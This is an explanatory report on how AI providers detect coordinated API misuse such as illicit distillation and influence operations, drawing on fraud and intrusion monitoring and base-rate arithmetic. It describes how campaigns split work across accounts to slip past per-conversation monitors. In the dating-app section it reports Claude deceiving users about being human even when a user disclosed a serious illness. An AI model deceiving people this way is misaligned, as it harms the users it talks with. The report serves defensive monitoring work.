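# Detecting coordinated misuse of AI APIs: lessons from payment-fraud and network-intrusion monitoring

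## What a campaign spread over many accounts looks like, and what the two older fields do

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. Most customers use it for ordinary work, but a few use it for things the companies forbid, such as fraud, hacking or copying the model itself, and some of these divide the work among many accounts. A *campaign* is misuse that one person or organisation, the *campaign operator*, directs through several accounts. Detecting campaigns is a new problem for AI companies. Banks have long had a similar problem in finding a few thefts among millions of honest payments, as have the people who defend computer networks against intruders.

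Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example of a prompt used in a coordinated campaign. The sender tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and draw conclusions from real data, with its reasoning set out in full. A business might send the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability of its model Claude. The senders wanted to train their own model on the answers. Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, is common and legitimate when a company does it with its own models. *Illicit distillation* means collecting the outputs at scale without permission.

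The scheme is visible only across many requests, in their volume, their repetitive wording, and how closely they match what a developer would need for training. In other campaigns, the operator splits one harmful task into innocent-looking pieces for different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) argues that monitors judging one conversation at a time miss these campaigns. A *stateful monitor* considers many conversations or accounts together.

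### What a provider sees of a request

A request is a short message from one computer to another. Anthropic's *Accessing the API* describes a request as containing the name of a model, the text for it, and an *API key*, a secret string that identifies the program to the provider. The provider uses the key to determine which customer is asking and whom to bill. Each request also has a source network address (an IP address), a time, and usually a label for the software that sent it.

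The provider also has the details that the customer gave at sign-up. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers its consumer products, lists name, email address, phone number and payment information. It also lists prompts and outputs, and technical data such as device type, time zone and a location inferred from the IP address. Businesses that buy API access come under separate terms, and a program running on a rented server reveals less about a user's device than a browser does.

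From all this, a provider learns a good deal about an account but less about who is behind it, because accounts and people do not match one to one. A lawful organisation may hold many keys, and Anthropic gives administrators tools to list and manage them. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send requests from a million people through one account. Providers let such customers attach an opaque label for each end user, such as a scrambled version of an internal user number. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends the label but does not require it. Anthropic has a similar field, which it may use to help detect abuse. The customer writes these labels, so their reliability depends on the customer's honesty.

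Some requests come through an intermediary. For example, a customer can buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Amazon bills the customer. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to several AI providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a request can carry a label identifying the end user, which lets a provider act against one abuser instead of a whole team's traffic.

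A *proxy reseller* can look much the same from the provider's side. It sells access through accounts it controls, often to customers the provider does not serve. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it describes resellers who provide access there through networks of fraudulent accounts on its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. At least one such network, with more than 20,000 accounts, mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An account that belongs to a campaign may therefore still carry many innocent requests.

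### How a bank screens a card payment

Card companies screen payments in stages, and the more thorough checks come after the payment has gone through. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system modelled on one their industrial partner runs. It handles a payment roughly as follows.

1. The shop's terminal queries the card issuer, which checks the PIN (for cards with a chip), the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For online payments this takes a few milliseconds.
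2. Blocking rules stop the payments that are plainly fraudulent. Investigators write them as if-then statements that use only the payment request itself, with no history. They have to be very precise, because every mistake turns away an honest customer.
3. The issuer authorises whatever is left. The system then adds history to the record: the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day, the place of the last one.
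4. More if-then rules and a statistical model score the payment for risk. One illustrative rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another on a different continent.
5. The riskiest payments become alerts. An investigator calls the cardholder, records the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and blocks the card if it was fraud.
6. If the system missed a fraud, the cardholder may find it on a statement and dispute it. When the dispute succeeds, the bank reverses the payment, which the trade calls a chargeback.

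The card's history, added at the third step, lets the system pick out a payment that is ordinary in itself but odd for this cardholder, such as an expensive camera bought on a card that has only ever paid for groceries. But the system compares each card only with its own past, and a campaign can run without any account departing from its usual behavior. An account that an operator opened last week to send data-analysis prompts has sent them since its first day, so its history shows no change.

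Fraud investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that they may start ignoring alerts when too many turn out to be false. Some recent systems therefore text the cardholder directly about the highest-risk cases, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. Either way, the bank ends up asking the cardholder, who knows whether they made the payment. The bank often gets an answer, although it may come weeks late.

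### How defenders watch a network

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors events on a computer or network for signs of an attack. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual parts. Sensors record and analyse events, such as a connection between two machines or a failed login. A central server collects the sensors' reports and may match them with one another, for instance by finding events from the same IP address. The system raises an alert when something meets a rule's conditions. The alert contains only basic information, so an analyst has to check the records to find out what happened. Systems that can also cut the connection are called intrusion prevention systems.

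Most of the rules are of two kinds. One is the signature, a pattern that matches a known threat, such as an email attachment with the file name of a known piece of malware. Signatures are quick and work well against familiar attacks, but they miss new attacks and many small variations on old ones. In the handbook's example, a rule that looks for "freepics.exe" does not match "freepics2.exe".

Anomaly detection instead builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model, the classic statement of this approach, compared records of what each user did with a statistical profile of that user's habits, on the assumption that break-ins show up as abnormal use. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, counts it among the early work that separated the two strategies. Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody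 has seen before, but it also produces many false alarms, because honest people do unusual things. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the system was learning what normal looks like, it will probably set off an alert the first time it does. A missed attack is a worse error, and it can happen when an intruder was already active during the learning period, because the profile then treats the intrusion as normal.

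Signature rules, as Scarfone and Mell point out, keep no memory of earlier requests, so they cannot catch an attack made up of several events when no single event is a clear sign of an attack. The data-analyst prompts in Anthropic's example closely fit this description. Anomaly rules also miss a campaign if each profile covers a single account, for the same reason that a card's history does not help.

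A more promising precedent is what the handbook calls network behaviour analysis, which looks for unusual flows of traffic across a network. One of its main uses is against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines overwhelm a target with requests. There too, a single request can be ordinary, so the defender has to look at the total. But a flood of requests large enough to knock out a website is hard to overlook, whereas tens of thousands of prompts can go unnoticed in the traffic of a large AI provider.

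### Four measures of a detector

Both fields judge a detector by the same few quantities. The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad.

People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that get flagged, with precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are actually bad. A tester can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate on a collection of known cases, but precision also depends on the base rate, or how common bad cases are. When bad cases are rare enough, a detector that did very well in testing can still raise mostly false alarms, as Axelsson showed for intrusion detection using Bayes' theorem. Precision determines how much of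 an analyst's working day is spent on innocent people. Making the detector more sensitive catches more bad cases but usually flags more innocent ones too.

All four quantities also depend on what counts as a case. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count cards instead of payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder reviews all the recent payments, so several frauds on one card amount to one discovery. An AI provider could count requests, accounts or whole campaigns. A detector that flags one account in ten from every campaign misses 90% of the accounts, but it misses no campaigns if investigators can get from the flagged accounts (the *seed accounts*) to the rest. That step is *account linking*, the inference that several accounts have the same operator.

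### Where the AI case differs

| | Card payments | Network intrusion | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender examines | A few fields: card, merchant, amount, time | Connections, log entries, files | Free text, plus account and connection data |
| Who the opponent is | A thief using someone else's card | An intruder, or an insider abusing access | Often the account holder |
| Who reports a missed case | The cardholder | Sometimes the victim, once damage shows | Usually nobody |
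| Whether one event can settle the matter | Often, once the cardholder answers | Sometimes, as with known malware | Seldom, since many requests have good and bad uses |
| What one account stands for | Usually one person or household | A user or a machine | One person, a firm with many keys, or a reseller's whole clientele |

The lack of complaints is probably the most serious of these differences. When a bank misses a fraud, the customer has a reason to report it. A campaign operator who opens and pays for an account and gets the expected answers has nothing to complain about, and any victims are elsewhere and may never learn that a model was involved. Stolen API keys are an exception, because the owner may notice the bill. Otherwise the provider has to detect the misuse itself, and a month with no detections may mean that there was no misuse or that the provider missed it.

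A prompt often states its purpose outright, while the basic record of a card payment shows almost nothing about what the buyer wants, so an AI provider may know far more about each event than a bank does. But the same request can be reworded endlessly, so exact signatures easily miss it, and even a provider that fully understands a prompt may not be able to tell whether the user means harm. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may own the program or may be planning to break into it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that its safeguards will occasionally flag legitimate security research and defensive work. A bank can call a cardholder about a suspicious payment, but asking the user wouldn't resolve a case like this, because the honest researcher and the attacker would give the same answer.

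Wrongly suspending a lawful customer with many keys can affect more people than wrongly blocking a bank card, which inconveniences one household. If the customer has not attached end-user labels, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over suspicious activity, and everyone who relies on that customer's product loses access to the model. Such customers also make some of the obvious clues less reliable. In one of its distillation cases, Anthropic pointed to shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. A lawful firm with forty keys may well pay for them all with one card and run them all on one schedule, though it has no need to register as forty unrelated customers.

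## What AI companies' threat reports show

A *threat report* is a provider's published account of misuse it found and stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI publish several a year, and much of what outsiders know about real campaigns comes from these reports. They are also relevant to the problem of telling a lawful firm with forty API keys from a coordinated campaign, because they disclose some of the evidence investigators used to conclude that one operator controlled many accounts.

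### From the first lead to the ban

The companies describe cases more than procedures, so readers have to infer how investigations work. Some leads come from other companies. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to investigate a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, as described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Other leads come from the provider's own searches. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company searches metadata (facts about a request other than its text) for irregular activity typical of proxy resellers. It has also built classifiers, models that sort requests into categories, to recognise attempts at distillation.

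Some operators give AI companies evidence of their own misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, and the drafts revealed how the operators tried to keep their social media activity secret. In October 2026 OpenAI announced bans on the accounts behind "Dark Clark", a Russian influence operation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used the model to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce any campaign material with it. People who use a chatbot for all their office work may show the AI company their plans, which card thieves do not do with banks. A monitor that looks only for harmful requests would miss this evidence, which is the most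 useful.

From the lead, investigators look for other accounts with the same operator and call the resulting group a cluster. They rely partly on judgement to decide how much resemblance is enough. In a case about technology and tariffs, OpenAI noticed that an X account from one influence operation had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier one. It judged the overlap too weak to link the two operations conclusively, but thought a connection more likely than before. Anthropic did link several clusters that it suspects belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they formed one operation. Unrelated criminals often share approaches and objectives, so this kind of resemblance is weak evidence unless the clusters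 also share something rarer.

Attribution means naming the person or organisation behind a cluster, and it usually requires facts from outside the provider's logs. Anthropic gives each actor a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group, so it can track actors without knowing their names. For GTG-20006, a hacking operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, it also reports evidence of who was responsible. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, and public reporting had already linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

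The ban can come late in this sequence. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so that it can act against the whole group. However, some of the misuse continues while investigators build the case.

Providers share their findings about misuse, which sometimes answers a question that one company could not answer alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's reporting with showing that an influence operation on Claude was linked to an actor whose ChatGPT operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Each company had logs of only one of the two operations.

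### How large the distillation campaigns were

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of illicit distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The same disclosure describes a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts. One reseller may therefore have supplied most of the fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic does not say how many of the network's accounts the three companies used.

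By September the figures were more than ten times larger. Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gave totals for five of them. These totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the table gives a daily average for each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
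| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as much per day over its two-week window. Anthropic does not say why it chose these windows or what DeepSeek was doing in May and June.

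Some of these campaigns sent very few requests per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Xiaomi's roughly 1,500 accounts averaged about 13 per day, and a single programmer can easily send more than that in a morning. Other campaigns sent far more per account. Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through one part of its operation in ten days by rotating among 273 accounts, or about 280 per account per day. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from about 3,500 accounts averages about 850 each. Even 850 would not be unusual for a business whose software calls the model automatically. A limit on each account's volume might therefore have slowed Alibaba, while also restricting some honest businesses, but it would not have affected Moonshot. These figures are averages, and Anthropic does not publish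 how evenly the work was spread across accounts.

The content of the requests had changed too, so the repetitive wording and narrow focus of the February campaigns are a poor guide to some of the September traffic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Such requests need not be repetitive or narrow, and individually they look like ordinary use because real customers wrote them for their own purposes.

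SenseTime, another of the seven, bought part of its material from data vendors, who had collected transcripts from people using Claude through intermediaries. These purchases involved no requests to Claude from SenseTime's own accounts, so there was nothing for a monitor of those accounts to detect. Anthropic presumably learned of them because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work.

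### What tied the accounts to companies

Anthropic names four kinds of evidence for the February cases: matching IP addresses, request metadata, indicators from the operators' servers and other infrastructure, and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It also gives some details for each company.

The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. Such signs help link accounts to one another, but they do not identify who is behind them. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A match like that is much harder to explain lawfully than shared payment methods or timing, especially when the accounts claim to belong to unrelated customers. Anthropic does not disclose which metadata it used, and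 it has an obvious reason not to, since an operator who knew would remove it.

For MiniMax, Anthropic again cites metadata and infrastructure, and adds that the timing of the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because many developers work to similar schedules. Anthropic also found this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This suggests central direction, because unrelated customers would probably have switched at more varied times.

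Anthropic discloses less in September. It claims "high confidence" in its attributions without defining the phrase, and it doesn't list the signals for each company. It also makes several claims about events that no provider can observe in its own traffic. For example, it says Alibaba used the harvested answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Request logs can show that somebody collected the answers, but the claim about training needs evidence from inside Alibaba. Anthropic quotes no such evidence, though it may well have some, since Alibaba's staff also used Claude to develop their training infrastructure and may have described it in their prompts.

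The Alibaba case also shows how account linking can mislead investigators. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who starts from one of those accounts and follows shared addresses or payment details will find a real cluster, but it belongs to a reseller whose customers include at least three competing companies. To identify which company sent a request, the investigator then has to sort the traffic within each account.

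Published counts do not always match either. In July CyberScoop, a trade news site, cited an earlier accusation by Anthropic that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. The September case study has about five times as many exchanges but mentions far fewer accounts. Different periods or different rules for what counts as an Alibaba account could explain the gap, but the case study does not address it.

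### The same accusation from OpenAI, Google and the US government

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers and that the company withholds from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that activity was low at the start of July and rose until 24 and 25 July. On those two days OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern, sent by 4,000 users, an average of about four each. By 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

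It is unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the campaign. Johnson writes that the company first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean that the campaign continued for four weeks while OpenAI observed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but investigators could have found that activity later by searching old records. The difference between four weeks and a few days matters greatly when judging the detector.

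OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and, to its credit, admitted that it did not know whether all the rest was related. 15,000 users copying one another's trick would look much like 15,000 users under one direction. Johnson points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution. When asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons".

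The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained publicly about a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its model Gemini. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The campaign was less than a thousandth the size of the one that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The two companies may have faced attacks of different sizes, or they may only have differed in how much activity they managed to link together.

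In April 2026 a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the agencies estimate these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as the core of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*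 (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The agencies' advisory names six companies, including StepFun, which is not among the seven in Anthropic's September report. The agencies therefore probably had at least one source besides Anthropic. The advisory also omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic's report includes. The agencies' figures are too vague to check Anthropic's against. "Millions of interactions" fits almost any count, including the roughly 190 million that Anthropic reports for five companies over a few months.

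### Campaigns that deceive people outside the conversation

Distillation harms the provider, which has records of it, but other campaigns harm third parties, and the facts that make the conduct wrong are outside the provider's records.

The clearest case is GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas on these apps, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or more than 90 for each person. About three in four profiles in users' feeds were run by Claude. The rest were real people whom the studio paid to handle what Claude could not, such as live video calls. Messages used up a quota, and users paid to refill it.

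A reviewer who opened any one of these conversations would have seen a chatbot playing a character, as many lawful companion apps do with their customers' knowledge and approval. The studio instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated, but a role-playing app might also tell its characters to stay in character. The decisive evidence was in the studio's advertising, which showed what it had told its customers. Anthropic says no single conversation revealed the deception or the money-making. In a few of the conversations it sampled, Claude's reasoning referred to the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character.

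Dividing the work among providers hid even more of the operation. Another company's small model suggested replies for the paid workers to send, and a third model made profile pictures. The suppliers of those models would have had even less reason for suspicion than Anthropic. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including many throwaway organisations and accounts employees held directly, and sent its findings to the other AI companies and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. It does not say what first led it to the studio. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy resellers, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts, so the first clue may have been unrelated to dating.

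*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI found an influence operation by starting from AI-generated comments that the operators had posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel and an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The people generating the comments wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through services that hid their location, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

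The operators used ChatGPT only for the promotional posts, not for the articles on the institute's website or its country reports, so OpenAI's logs contained no record of most of the deception. Investigators instead examined a sample of 36 articles on the website linked to the institute's supposed experts. They found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. One phrase about German politics made sense only as a literal translation from a Slavic language. Any journalist could have made these checks without access to anyone's prompts. OpenAI could add the link between the posts and accounts that very likely originated in Russia, but it could not establish how those operators were related to a handful of people in Israel who also seemed to represent the institute.

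### How far to trust the reports

Threat reports contain only the campaigns that somebody caught, so they undercount misuse and skew the evidence about which signals work. Shared payment methods and metadata that leads to named employees appear in the reports because some operators were careless. Operators who left neither may be missing from the reports, and a detector built on the published signals would have the same gap. Data retention terms also put some misuse out of reach. Anthropic says that researchers tied to states of concern have abused zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs.

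The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to warn other defenders, but readers cannot infer from these cases how common each kind of campaign is, or whether most campaigns resemble Alibaba's or are much smaller and more routine.

Without denominators, readers also cannot use the reports to estimate any of the four measures of a detector. Anthropic does not say what share of its accounts the 24,000 were, which would help to fix the base rate. Readers would also need to know how many accounts the company flagged or banned by mistake to calculate precision, and roughly how many campaigns it missed to calculate the detection rate. One figure in the September report comes closer than the rest. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what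 it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban based on affiliation alone would therefore have affected mainly civilian scientists, though Anthropic might reply that many of them were evading its access rules anyway.

The numerators also need care. Resellers mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two before counting. A headline could also use either of Anthropic's two figures for Zhipu, which may both be right: 770,609 exchanges for a single pipeline, and over 3 million for everything it attributed to the company in the same ten days.

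The companies also have an interest in what they report. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with those of the firms they accuse. Anthropic also supports US controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and it used its February disclosure to defend them. Critics of the controls say the rapid progress of Chinese AI companies proves that the policy has failed. Anthropic answered that the progress depends in significant part on copying American models, and that copying at scale itself takes advanced chips. A finding of large-scale distillation therefore helps the company defend a position it already held. The September report also contains claims that flatter Anthropic. In it, the company says that Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards were too strong, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because it considered their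 safeguards weaker.

The accusations are not false just because they are convenient for the companies making them. The reports also include embarrassing details that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Anthropic discloses that Claude stayed in character for the dating studio in effectively all the exchanges the company sampled, and that Alibaba got millions of answers a day from Claude.

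In *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Axios noted the timing of the April memo, which appeared as President Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing to seek economic concessions. Qian, an analyst, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats the copying as real but doubts that Washington's plans will worry the Chinese companies.

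A reply from Moonshot to the accusations would help in weighing the evidence, but the company did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before the site published its July article. Johnson also approached Moonshot for his September article, which contains no reply.

The best corroboration for the distillation claims is that separate providers accuse the same companies. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, takes this as support for Anthropic's February account. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both accused Moonshot. These accusations make it more likely that the named companies engaged in distillation, but they don't corroborate Anthropic's counts, since OpenAI cannot see Anthropic's traffic. The advisory may be weaker corroboration than its three signatures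 suggest, because the providers share their findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence.

Hacking and influence operations are easier to check because they leave evidence in places the provider does not control. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a technique that GTG-20006 used against hotel guests. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that researchers supposedly affiliated with the Burke Institute said they were not, which they could know without seeing OpenAI's logs.

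## Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Threat reports give the number of campaign accounts a company caught, but not the number of innocent accounts it flagged. When misuse is rare, the flagged accounts can easily include more innocent ones than guilty ones, even if the detector is seldom wrong.

Axelsson uses a medical test to explain why most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people (1%) also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

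Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reasoning back from evidence to its cause, gives the same result in symbols. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Bad cases that the detector flags make up a share b × d of all cases, and innocent cases that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives precision:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

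When misuse is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on how the false-positive rate f compares with the base rate b. If the two are equal, about half of all alarms are false even when the detector catches every case of misuse. For most alarms to be right, f has to be lower than b, which is hard to achieve when b is one in many thousands.

### Two break-ins among a million records

Axelsson applied the theorem to an imaginary office network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records (security log entries) a day. Intruders attack twice a day, and each attack leaves traces in ten records. So 20 records in a million contain traces of an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

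Suppose the detector catches every bad record and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000. It then raises 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, for a precision of 66%. If it wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, which would be an excellent error rate in many other jobs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for the same 20 true ones. Precision then drops to about 2%, which makes the alarms almost useless.

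Missing some attacks lowers precision much less. With the stricter false-positive rate and a detection rate of 70%, the detector raises 14 true alarms and 10 false ones, so precision is still 58%. A defender who wants alarms worth reading therefore gains more by cutting false positives than by catching the last few attacks.

The absence of an alarm is not very informative either, because a record picked at random is already almost certain to be innocent. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge detectors of rare events, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of these records correctly.

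Axelsson chose these numbers as reasonable assumptions, without measuring them. He also had little evidence on how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, and might then ignore it even if they had time to check every warning. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raised a similar concern about fraud investigators, but neither they nor Axelsson specified the precision at which analysts stop paying attention.

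### Ten million accounts

A hypothetical AI provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to a misuse campaign. The base rate is 1 in 2,000, or 25 times the rate in the office network. The provider's test reads each account's prompts, catches 90% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It flags 4,500 campaign accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 31%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose more than two innocent customers for each campaign account it removed.

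Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% raises precision to 82%. That would be precise enough for choosing which accounts an analyst should review, but about 1,000 of the flagged accounts would still belong to innocent customers. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), who studied fake accounts on Facebook, point out that a large network cannot disable every account it detects when many of them belong to real users.

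The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 90% of bad cases.

| Base rate | 1% of innocent cases flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

When misuse becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision where it was.

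Roughly one in 10,000 card payments in Europe is fraudulent. If a detector flagged 0.1% of honest payments, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A bank can work with such a low rate because it can ask the cardholder whether they made the payment, but an AI provider has no equally reliable person to ask.

Test results can look much better than this because researchers usually include plenty of misuse in their test data. One part of the test collection in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has 582 transcripts in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and 583 innocent ones. The paper reports how much misuse each monitor catches when it may flag up to 10% of innocent transcripts. A monitor that caught all the misuse and flagged 10% of the innocent transcripts would have a precision of 91% on this part. If it flagged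 the invented provider's accounts at the same rates, its precision would be 0.5%.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate, because it changes with the share of harmful cases. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a better choice because it does not depend on how common misuse is. But a 10% false-positive rate is a generous limit. They write that a company can stop or escalate only a small fraction of innocent traffic, and one innocent transcript in ten is a lot for a large provider.

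### Adding another test

A provider can also keep its imperfect test and run a second test on the accounts it flags. Suppose the hypothetical provider has a payment test, which looks for cards and billing details that several accounts share. It catches 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The payment test would be nearly useless if run on all 10 million accounts, because it would raise about 100,000 false alarms and fewer than 4% of the accounts it flagged would belong to campaigns.

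The provider instead runs the payment test only on the 14,500 accounts that the prompt test has flagged. The payment test confirms 3,600 of the 4,500 campaign accounts and only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent ones, so precision rises from 31% to about 97%. However, 1,400 of the 5,000 campaign accounts now escape, because the prompt test missed 500 and the payment test missed another 900. That may be acceptable if investigators can use the 3,600 as seed accounts to find the rest.

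Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a staged system of this kind for screening conversations with Claude. A lightweight classifier checks the conversations and sends only the exchanges it flags to a more accurate classifier that costs more to run. This costs much less than running the second classifier on everything. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, Anthropic can let it flag more innocent exchanges without annoying users. Flagging freely also matters because an exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

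The 97% in the example is correct only if the two tests make mistakes independently, and often they don't. Independence would mean that an innocent account that fails the prompt test still has only the usual 1% chance of failing the payment test. But if a lawful firm pays for forty accounts with one card and uses them all for the same kind of data analysis, those accounts will probably fail both tests.

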